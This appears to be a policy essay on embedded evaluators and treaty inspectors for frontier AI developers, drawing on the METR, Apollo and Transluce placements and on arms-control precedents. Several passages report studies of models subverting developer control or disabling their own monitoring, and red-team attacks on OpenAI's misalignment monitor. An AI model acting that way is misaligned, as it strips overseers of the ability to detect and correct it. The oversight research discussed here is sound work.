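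At both companies the evaluators work on equipment that the developer provides. This is sensible for security, because an evaluator who leaves everything on the developer's machines has less for attackers to steal. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. If the developer can log activity on its machines, however, it can see which files the evaluators open and guess what they suspect. That may not matter much when the company has invited the evaluators, but an inspector looking for a hidden training run would not want the developer to know about the search.

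### Apollo's claims and Cotra's objection

On 30 September, Apollo had proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report the results publicly. It presented the principles as a minimal starting point and warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

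At OpenAI, Apollo is testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. One transcript of a model disabling its own monitoring while working would refute the third claim, but confirming it would require records of nearly all internal use and a reliable way to search them. With narrow access, Apollo might still find a violation, but finding none would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

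Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the AI safety pilot, EconoTimes reported on 4 December 2026 in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI was limiting the work to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

OpenAI describes the pilot more generously. It says it is providing models, training records, monitoring information, computing power and help from staff, and it calls the present work a first phase. Transluce, too, expects broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and accepts that the pilots may satisfy the White House accord, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI did not mention when it announced them. His argument seems right on the published terms.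 Access to selected checkpoints and records is useful, but an employee on a safety team would not normally have to negotiate for each new kind of document.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, doubts that verification is the right job for evaluators yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company has published claims covering all the important questions. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra would rather see outsiders investigate open questions by forming hypotheses and testing them in different ways.

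Cotra also wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competing companies could then copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists with no stake in faster AI development could join the discussion. Outsiders could also tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one, which is nearly impossible when they see only a verdict.

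An inspectorate could not work entirely in Cotra's way, because it needs a rule before it can find anyone in breach. But if nobody yet knows which measurements reveal a dangerous training run, negotiators who write a rule now may choose the wrong ones. Private evaluators are free to follow an unexpected result, so they could help identify the right measurements before the rule is written.

### METR's reports on Anthropic

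METR's first report after the Anthropic announcement, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was not part of the new arrangement. The review, dated 20 October, drew only on the company's internal risk report from August. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor edits after hearing the company's comments but changed none of its conclusions.

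The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one and less because of the company's safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

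Anthropic gave METR far more information for its next assessment, including the private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

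The second document concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the company's public and private statements. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the METR staff involved judged that the acceleration was probably about twofold for capabilities on well-specified tasks.

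Anthropic's public sentence may have been technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Learning that the company was less certain in private than in public is probably the clearest benefit of inside access so far, since nobody outside could have known it. Such uncertainty is also a problem for numerical limits. If a treaty capped acceleration at a factor of two, an inspector with an estimate of 1.97 and a wide margin of error could not honestly report either compliance or a breach.

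In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

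METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. This makes the redactions a bigger problem. Readers could reasonably have trusted METR to report a single clear measurement correctly, but here they have to trust its judgement on a difficult question, which Cotra hoped they could avoid.

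METR's November team had much better access than the October reviewers, but lost most of its best evidence to redaction. The October reviewers faced a possible veto yet had nothing removed, probably because their review contained little that a competitor could use. Evaluators who see more have more to redact, so better access does not necessarily leave the public better informed.

Six people is also a small team for this work, compared with the 15 to 20 the Federal Reserve assigns to a single large bank. Before the placement began, Gyges argued that METR was too small to check Anthropic and too close to it socially, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had. In the November assessment, METR disagreed with Anthropic on a sensitive point. This suggests that Gyges was too pessimistic about whether METR would publish unwelcome findings, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

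OpenAI's four placements have not yet produced comparable reports. METR reported on 22 October that, in an earlier exercise, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. As in the similar test at Anthropic in March, one or two skilled people could find problems in a short visit because they had a narrow target and permission to attack it.

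### Employees who talk to evaluators

Files often make sense only after someone explains them. An engineer can say why a test was abandoned, or that everyone ignores a certain alarm. Apollo may talk to OpenAI's researchers, but it may publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

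The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and a company should not have to answer for a remark over lunch as though it were an official statement. But it may discourage the most important conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager switched off a monitor during a training run. To publish this, Apollo must either find it in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If only four people knew about the monitor, Apollo's question would reveal to the company that one of them had talked.

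OpenAI has also dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with METR, an organisation it invites to test its systems. Whether or not the allegation is correct, other employees now know that OpenAI regards some disclosures to an approved evaluator as grounds for dismissal. Those who are unsure what they may share will probably share less than they are allowed to.

Before its inspectors arrived, an inspectorate would need to settle what employees could safely tell them. The agreement could list subjects that employees may discuss with inspectors without asking their employer, and forbid retaliation for answers on those subjects. Inspectors would also need to hold many routine interviews, including with people who know nothing of interest, so that meeting an inspector would not identify anyone as a source. When inspectors did hear something important, they would do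 best to look for the same fact in the records and cite only the records. This would protect the employee and produce stronger evidence.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined this question in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November. They collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

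The researchers then selected the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk and looked for a public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

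The study relies only on public evidence, so it cannot show that companies ignored 86% of these findings. A developer that fixed a weakness quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies sometimes have good reasons for silence, since details of a repaired safeguard may help people attack the next one. The true share of findings without a response is therefore probably lower than 86%, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

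An embedded evaluator with access to code changes and monitoring settings could check a month later whether a reported vulnerability can still be exploited. The study covers the period before the autumn placements, so it describes the system they are meant to improve. Belfer Center researchers also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A simple version would require a company to respond to each serious finding within, say, 30 days, and give the evaluator the right to test the response.

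### Why inspectors from foreign states are a different case

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and all six signatories of the White House accord are American. These placements are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would treat an official it had not chosen, from a government it distrusted. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest. An inspector sent by a rival state would fail that screening, because the state would send its own inspector in order to have someone loyal to it inside the developer.

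No one has measured how well embedded outsiders detect deliberate deception. METR's three-week exercises tested the companies' monitoring of AI systems, with the companies' cooperation. To test the evaluators themselves, a few people at the company could plant false entries in the job logs, or hide a small training run among ordinary experiments, and see whether the embedded team noticed. A developer could run this test now with a private evaluator. The result would still overstate how well inspectors would detect deception organised by a state, because a company's exercise would involve only a handful of people and no intelligence service.

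When METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, it published its disagreement, and Anthropic could still reject the finding. Under a treaty, the same finding might oblige the company to stop a training run worth billions of dollars, or lead another government to abandon its own limits. Anthropic would then have stronger reasons to contest the measurement and withhold doubtful records, so METR's good access in October does not show that such access would continue under a treaty.

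The redactions raise the hardest problem. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because it might speed up other AI developers' work. An American evaluator can read such evidence in confidence and leave it out of the report, but a Chinese inspector at Anthropic would report to a government that wants its own developers to catch up. The information may reach those developers if the inspector sees what METR saw. But if Beijing receives only what METR could publish, it gets a conclusion without most of the supporting evidence, from people it has no particular reason to trust.

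## Whose inspectors they are, and what they can order

The inspectors an agreement places inside Anthropic could be Chinese officials, staff of an international body, a team from several countries' regulators, or employees of a private organisation that all the governments had approved. Any of them might draw the same conclusion from the same job log, but they would report it to different employers, some of which could act on it much faster than others.

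### Four possible employers

| | Who appoints them? | Who pays them? | Who can dismiss them? | Who receives the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials of the rival state | Their own government, usually with the host state's consent | Their own government | Their own government | Their own government, which may take it to a joint commission |
| Staff of a treaty body | The head of the body | The member states | The head of the body | The head of the body, then its governing council |
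| Joint team of national supervisors | Each regulator, for its own members | Each regulator | Each regulator, for its own members | All the regulators at once |
| Private evaluators accredited by several states | Their organisation, once the states have accredited it | A fund that the states control | Their organisation; the states can withdraw accreditation | The states that accredited it |

The table's entries for rival officials and treaty bodies follow arms-control practice. Nobody has set up the other two types for AI, so the table describes a version of each in which the developer does not control the inspectors' funding.

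The best argument for using the rival state's officials as inspectors is that the government with the most doubts hears from its own people. Beijing, for example, would not have to trust anyone else's choice of inspectors or summary of what they saw. Two governments can also begin without first founding an organisation, and each has a reason to treat the other's inspectors decently while its own are working on the other's territory. The drawback is that an accusation from a rival persuades few other countries, since they may think it is politically motivated.

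Using a treaty body's staff as inspectors makes more sense as more states take part. If ten states inspected each other, they would need 90 arrangements (10 × 9), whereas two states need only two. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that a neutral secretariat avoids this problem, and that governments find its conclusions harder to dismiss as politically motivated. It would also give a voice to countries that have a stake in AI safety but too few experts to run their own inspections.

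A joint team at an American developer might consist of an American, a Chinese and a Singaporean supervisor. Its main advantage is that the American member could use powers under American law, so the team would not have to wait for an international council to meet. Joint teams from the European Central Bank and national regulators have supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014. However, those countries have given the central bank final authority, which the United States and China would be very unlikely to give anyone. The United States would also need to create an AI supervisor first. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for one on the grounds that no other form of regulation would work, but accepts that giving officials so much discretion carries risks. Those risks are greater when some of the officials answer to a foreign government.

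Private evaluators already exist, know the work and can pay more than a civil service. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such evaluators credible. Under its conditions, frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, no payment should depend on what the evaluators find, and the evaluators should keep full editorial control. An organisation could meet all these conditions and the Chinese government might still see it as American. States that wanted to accredit it jointly would have to add conditions,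 such as staff from several countries and a budget that no single government could cut off.

### What earlier treaties chose

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms-control agreements. In April 2026, about 60 arms-control professionals, young researchers and students spent two days working out what it might imply for AI. *Who Watches?*, by one of the teams (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), sorts 99 verification mechanisms, or arrangements for checking compliance, by who did the inspecting. The mechanisms come from 31 agreements dating from 1959 to 2015.

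Bilateral agreements contained 61 of the mechanisms, and in 58 of these the parties inspected each other. Multilateral agreements contained 38. The parties inspected each other in 53% of those (about 20), a body created by the treaty did it in 26% (about 10), and the parties used an outside body in 21% (about 8), as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty uses the IAEA. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who count 33 treaties in the same data, report that multilateral agreements used institutional inspectors about ten times as often as bilateral ones, 47.4% of the time against 4.9%.

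Institutional inspectors also tended to get access to whole areas, while party-on-party inspectors could examine particular items more closely. At an AI developer, an area might be everything that runs in a data centre, and an item might be a single training run. Institutions used remote monitoring, such as permanently running cameras, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. Bilateral treaties relied more on each side's own intelligence. They contain all ten clauses in the database that forbid interfering with the other side's satellites and similar equipment, and all seven that forbid hiding things from that equipment.

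Institutions ran most challenge inspections, which a state requests when it suspects a particular violation. They accounted for 9 of the 13 in the database, despite running only 21 of the 99 mechanisms. That is about 43% of institutional mechanisms, compared with 5% of party-on-party ones. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. This is plausible, since a government may find it easier to admit an international civil servant than an officer from the rival that has just accused it of cheating.

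None of this shows which kind of inspector catches more violations, because the database records only what states agreed to. They may have picked an arrangement because it was cheap, familiar or easy to evade. The choice also depends heavily on the number of parties, so there are hardly any bilateral treaties with institutional inspectors to compare with the rest. The 58 party-on-party mechanisms weren't all decided separately either, because American and Soviet negotiators reused clauses from one treaty to the next. A right to demand a challenge inspection may also go unused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to use it when the suspected violator had a powerful protector.

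The two teams drew different advice from the same records. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments start with bilateral oversight of AI developers and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider bilateral exchanges insufficient and want a new organisation built for the purpose.

### Thirty inspectors outside a missile factory

The closest precedent for resident inspectors from a rival state is the *INF Treaty* (1987), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. Most inspections were short visits, but Article XI gave each side the right to watch the gates of one missile plant on the other's territory continuously for 13 years.

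The Americans chose Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, because the plant there had assembled the banned SS-20. It still made a legal intercontinental missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's, so it was hard to tell from outside whether the plant was obeying the treaty. The United States had no plant with this problem, so the Soviets watched a former missile plant that the Hercules company ran in Magna, Utah.

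Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant. The first American team of 19 arrived in July 1988, according to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, part of an official history that the Federation of American Scientists has put online. Both sides' inspectors lived just outside the gates. The Soviets built the Americans a residence and offices, and from mid-August the team included staff from a private contractor, according to the same history. A government with few AI experts of its own could also hire contractors and send them abroad as evaluators under its own authority.

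Inspectors under the INF Treaty could not enter the factories. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes how Soviet inspectors in Utah checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. The Americans did the same at Votkinsk, where they could weigh and measure large loads and use CargoScan, an enormous X-ray machine, on railcars carrying missiles. They only had to determine whether the object in front of them was an SS-20.

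Even so, the details took a long time to settle. Problems went from the site to the two governments and then to a joint body in Geneva, the Special Verification Commission. The parties did not sign a memorandum on equipment and procedures until December 1989, about 17 months after monitoring began, according to FAS. By then, the Los Angeles Times (1989) had reported that American officials were concerned about technological "overkill", because some monitoring instruments were so complex that they caused delays.

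In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether CargoScan was ready for use, and a missile left the plant during the dispute. The American inspectors could watch and report its departure, but they had no authority to stop it. The governments resolved the dispute, and monitoring continued. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the incident a rare low point, and FAS describes it as the major exception in two years that otherwise went as the negotiators had intended.

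The inspectors stayed for the full 13 years, outlasting the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that rivals can tolerate each other's resident inspectors for a long time, but weaker evidence that such inspectors catch cheating, because there may have been none at Votkinsk. The parties also eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty, but other inspection teams confirmed most of the eliminations by watching them.

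A factory gate is also much easier to watch than an AI developer. An SS-20 missile was over 16 metres long and had to leave by road or rail, but a model's weights can be sent out over a network cable. Inspectors at a data centre's gate would also have no access to its job logs.

*Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that only the United States and the Soviet Union were responsible for carrying out the treaty, but many of the missiles were in allied countries, which had to consent to inspections. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have the same problem if an American developer trained its models in a data centre abroad.

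### How the IAEA and the OPCW act on a finding

The IAEA's inspectors are international civil servants appointed by its director general. Under the agency's Statute, competence and integrity come first in recruitment, followed by a wide spread of nationalities, and staff may not take instructions from any government. The OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has similar rules and about 100 inspectors.

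Neither body normally embeds inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, or two to three per facility. Between visits, the IAEA uses seals, sensors and more than 1,400 surveillance cameras.

An IAEA inspector who finds something wrong reports it to the director general, who passes it to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The board decides whether the state has broken its obligations. If it has, the board reports the breach to the UN Security Council and can also call on the state to remedy it. Only the Security Council can then impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can block them, including the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers.

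This can take weeks or years. In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection of two suspicious sites. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the board found it in breach and referred the case to the Security Council. Iran's secret nuclear work became public in August 2002, but the board did not make a similar finding until September 2005 and did not send the case to the Security Council until February 2006.

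At the OPCW, reports go to the director-general and then to an Executive Council of 41 states. The council can ask a state to correct a problem by a deadline. If the state does not comply, the conference of all members can suspend its rights or recommend joint measures, and the most serious cases go to the United Nations. In April 2021 the conference suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, over chemical attacks, including three in March 2017.

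Once a state requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The state under suspicion has no vote. This makes an inspection hard to block, but the rule helps only if a state requests one.

### What the AI proposals choose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent superintelligence until somebody can build it safely, has worked out the inspectors' powers in the most detail. It has published two drafts that give the inspectors different employers.

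*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany a 2025 book, places the inspectors in a treaty body. A council of 15 states, the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members, would govern it. A majority could order a challenge inspection, so even the United States or China could be outvoted. The body's own auditors would also work inside high-risk organisations.

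The other version, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives the United States and China far more control. At first, they are the council's only members. They supply the embedded auditors, receive everything the technical body learns, and can each veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting where power lies, and expect that neither country would rely on anyone else's verification.

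The proposed agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, the calculations that chips perform. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times that many. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing before training began. Either could refuse or ask for changes after checking whether the code used only techniques from an approved list. If a model later showed worrying abilities, the technical body could pause the run. If the body could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off until it could.

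The two drafts also differ on what happens if the inspectors do not reply. In the treaty-body version, a developer may go ahead with a run of this size after 30 days without a reply, although the inspectors can extend the deadline. In the version by Scher and colleagues, no reply counts as a refusal. A slow or understaffed inspectorate would therefore hold up runs that the treaty-body version would let through.

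Under Scher and colleagues' draft, once the council approves a challenge inspection, the host state must give access within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But approval requires consensus, so the United States and China, which both sit on the council, could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The treaty-body draft avoids this by using a majority vote, but both countries would have to accept that other states could outvote them. The OPCW's 12-hour rule might be a reasonable compromise, though only on a council with enough members for a vote to be meaningful.

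Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose taking the decision to inspect away from governments. A monitoring network would track electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and an anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. However, a sensitive trigger would cause many false alarms.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published on the legal website Just Security, argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. If so, inspectors would mainly have to reassure each side that the other was still holding back, quickly enough that neither resumed the race out of fear, rather than frighten anyone into compliance. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published the following day, adds that states could constrain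 development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. These measures would help establish what a developer had done and inform others, but someone would still need the authority to stop the developer.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues for permanent national oversight, with a few people from independent organisations inside each American developer at all times. They would read the company's internal messages and logs, talk to executives and be able to contact the government directly. After an incident, the government could send them to investigate.

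Leicht prefers private evaluators to officials for practical reasons. The US government does not have enough experts, and its departments are competing for control of AI policy, so expertise built up in one might be wasted if another won. Evaluators already get on with the companies' safety teams, who would stop talking openly if an intelligence officer joined the conversation. He also thinks that officials inside private companies would give the government too much power, and cites the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese firms as a warning.

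The evaluators would have almost no authority of their own. Pressing the "red button" Leicht describes would alert someone in government, who would then decide what to do. For now he expects the government to act through phone calls from the White House, because companies are reluctant to defy the White House, but he would prefer a law. The administration could begin his plan without Congress or a treaty, but the evaluators would inform only the US government. For an international agreement, they would also have to alert other governments directly, or those governments would at least need proof that the evaluators had withheld nothing from them.

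### Observing, reporting, demanding and halting

These proposals and precedents combine four powers that are easier to judge separately. An inspector may be able to observe the work, report on it, demand that the developer fix a problem, or order the work to stop.

| | Observe | Report to | Demand a remedy | Halt work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF gate inspectors | Large vehicles leaving one plant | Their own government | Their government, through the joint commission | Nobody on the inspecting side |
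| IAEA and OPCW inspectors | Declared sites, and some others | The head of the body | The governing council | Nobody directly; the UN Security Council can apply pressure |
| Scher and colleagues' inspectors | Training code, data and chips | The technical body, the United States and China | The council | Inspectors before a run; the technical body during it, subject to veto |
| Leicht's evaluators | Staff, messages and logs | The US government | The US government | The US government |

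Arms-control inspectors have rarely been able to halt anything, so the best precedents for that power come from national regulation. Scher and colleagues mention that American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a government inspector is present. If the inspector leaves, work must stop even if nobody orders it. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can legally shut a plant down.

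Governments can already stop AI developers on their own territory. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. As the title suggests, a government that can only do nothing or shut AI down needs an option in between, which an inspector with several limited powers could provide.

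### A training run that finishes on Sunday

Suppose an embedded inspector at an American developer checks the job logs at 10 p.m. on a Friday and finds a prohibited training run. It has been going for 58 days under a misleading label and will finish in 48 hours.

If the inspector may only observe, the training run will finish. The inspector can copy the job records and hash the checkpoints as evidence for the later dispute, but by then the developer will have the model.

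If inspectors have the power to report, the outcome depends on whom they can reach and how quickly. A Chinese official could reach Beijing within minutes, and Beijing could call Washington on Saturday morning. One of Leicht's evaluators would call the US government directly, which is faster still. A private evaluator without such a contact might have to wait for the next scheduled report. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends publishing reports at least quarterly, along with clear ways to escalate urgent findings like this one.

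Embedded inspectors have the great advantage of already being inside, because formal procedures would be too slow. Under Scher and colleagues' rules for disputes, the United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Even if Beijing complained immediately, the acknowledgement might not come until 10 a.m. on Sunday, and the explanation until Wednesday night. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is slower, the host may take up to 108 hours to let a challenge team into the site after it reaches the country, so inspectors who landed on Saturday night might not get in until Thursday morning.

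A demand for a remedy might be enough if the company's leaders did not know about the run, because they would probably stop it themselves, if only to avoid blame. But leaders who had approved the run could delay through the weekend by asking for clarification.

The remaining option is to let inspectors order a halt to training. Training can resume from a checkpoint, so a short pause does little lasting harm if the inspector is wrong. If the run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2.50 an hour each, a 72-hour pause wastes $18 million. A frontier developer could afford this occasionally, but a rival state might want to impose it every week. An agreement could therefore let inspectors order a pause of up to 72 hours, limit the number each state may order in a year, and require a council decision to extend one. For comparison, Scher and colleagues would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in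 each country.

An order to stop the run would also have to cover the checkpoints, with inspectors controlling access to them until the governments had decided what to do. After 58 of the 60 days, the latest checkpoint is probably almost as capable as the finished model would be, and someone could copy it to another data centre and complete the last two days of training there.

If the company refused, only American authorities could enforce the order. A joint team would be most useful here, because its American member could issue the order. But the agreement would have to oblige that official to act when a foreign colleague presented the agreed evidence. If the official could choose whether to act, China would be relying on an American's goodwill when it suspected American cheating.

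If the US government supported the run, it could tell its supervisor to do nothing. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the government would have a duty to halt any run above the limit, and the technical body could order a pause, but the United States could veto that order. No inspection system can force a nuclear-armed state to stop a computer. The order would still matter, because Washington would have to defy it openly. China would know by Saturday that the run was a government's decision and not a company's mistake, and could respond while it was still going.

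The best time to stop this run was 58 days earlier. Scher and colleagues would require written approval from both countries' inspectors for permitted runs, which would let an inspector stop a run at that point. An agreement could extend this by making approvals expire, say, every seven days. Each large job would then need fresh signatures to continue, and the data centre's software would suspend any job without them. A run with a false label might still have obtained its first signatures, but the inspector could refuse to sign the next approval, without having to reach a minister or persuade a council on Friday night. Each side could abuse this by withholding signatures to slow the other down, but the other could retaliate in the same way. Votkinsk and Magna had a similar reciprocity, because the treatment of each side's inspectors depended on how that side treated the other's.

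## Letting inspectors see without giving away secrets

An inspector who has to approve a training run every seven days needs to understand it, and could then probably help a competitor copy it. The inspector's government may also learn how to build or attack the model from the same evidence that shows the developer is following the rules.

Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off. They argue that its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond the fact being checked, and how much the other side can already find out by spying. There would be no trade-off if a check revealed only whether the developer had complied, or only what foreign intelligence services already knew.

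Fear of exposing secrets has obstructed inspections before. Saddam Hussein hindered UN inspectors in Iraq partly because they might expose how his regime protected itself. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspection system, partly because inspectors would have needed to gather information about the civilian biotechnology industry. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against adding inspections because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

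### What a developer has to hide

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Checks that touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without paying to train it | Confirming which checkpoint the developer tested; rerunning tests; examining the model's internals |
| Training methods | Train better models with fewer chips | Reading code, job logs and staff messages; interviewing researchers |
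| Customer data | Spy on the customers | Reading transcripts of a model's work; investigating incidents |
| Security weaknesses | Break in and steal everything else | Reading access logs and security alerts; testing monitoring systems |
| Military work | Learn what a state's forces can do, and where | Counting chips; visiting data centres; reading job logs |

The weights may be the most valuable item in the table, but they are fairly easy to protect from inspectors. The largest models' weights take up several terabytes, so nobody can memorise them. Inspectors can identify a checkpoint by its hash and run their tests on the company's own machines.

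A training method, by contrast, may fit in a sentence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. A rival that heard about such a method from an inspector could try it on a single server. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the most useful thing an inspector could pass on may be which ideas worked at full scale.

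Security weaknesses need special treatment because an attacker could use them to steal all the other secrets. Inspectors might need to know that a weakness exists and when the company repaired it, but they could wait until after the repair for the technical details. For military work, even a count of chips may reveal too much, since armed forces may not want a rival to know where their computers are. Scher and colleagues would therefore use more automated checks at sensitive facilities and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

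### Managed access at a chemical plant

Managed access is a set of rules that lets inspectors establish a fact while the host hides unrelated secrets. The most detailed version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which covers inspections that one state requests because it suspects another of violating the convention. After the inspectors reach the site, they and the host take the following steps.

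1. The host briefs the inspectors, gives them a map, and points out any equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the suspicion. At most declared sites, the briefing and the discussion of the inspectors' plan may take no more than three hours.
2. The inspectors write a plan that lists the areas they want to enter, and show it to the host.
3. The two sides negotiate how much access the inspectors get to each place. The inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods and go further only if they need to.
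4. The host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to whether particular listed chemicals are present. It may also limit the inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose, or in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.
5. The host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway.
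6. The inspectors discard any material that turns out to be irrelevant.

Without the duty to offer other proof, a host could hide a violation by calling it a trade secret. Even with it, the two sides may disagree about what is reasonable, and the inspectors may leave with a suspicion they can neither confirm nor dismiss.

The convention also bars nationals of the accusing and the accused state from the inspection team. Choussat and Khoja's proposal would give up this protection, because the inspectors would come from the rival state.

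No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, as Scher notes, so nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute. There is more experience with routine inspections. NACWC, India's authority for the convention, describes a similar briefing at the country's chemical plants, after which inspectors may enter the site, ask questions and examine records. This shows that private companies can accept the procedure, but a plant that has declared its work and expects inspectors has much less to hide than one under suspicion.

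### The same steps for code and logs

Suppose an agreement forbids developers from penalising models for what they write in their reasoning. Google disclosed in October 2026 that it had done this by accident. Inspectors checking compliance would want to read the code that calculates rewards, which sits in the developer's shared code repository alongside a great deal that a competitor would like to see.

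An engineer could delete files during a three-hour briefing, whereas a chemical plant can't be removed in that time. The company would therefore have to give the inspectors a hash of the whole repository, including its history, before the briefing began, so that they could detect any later change.

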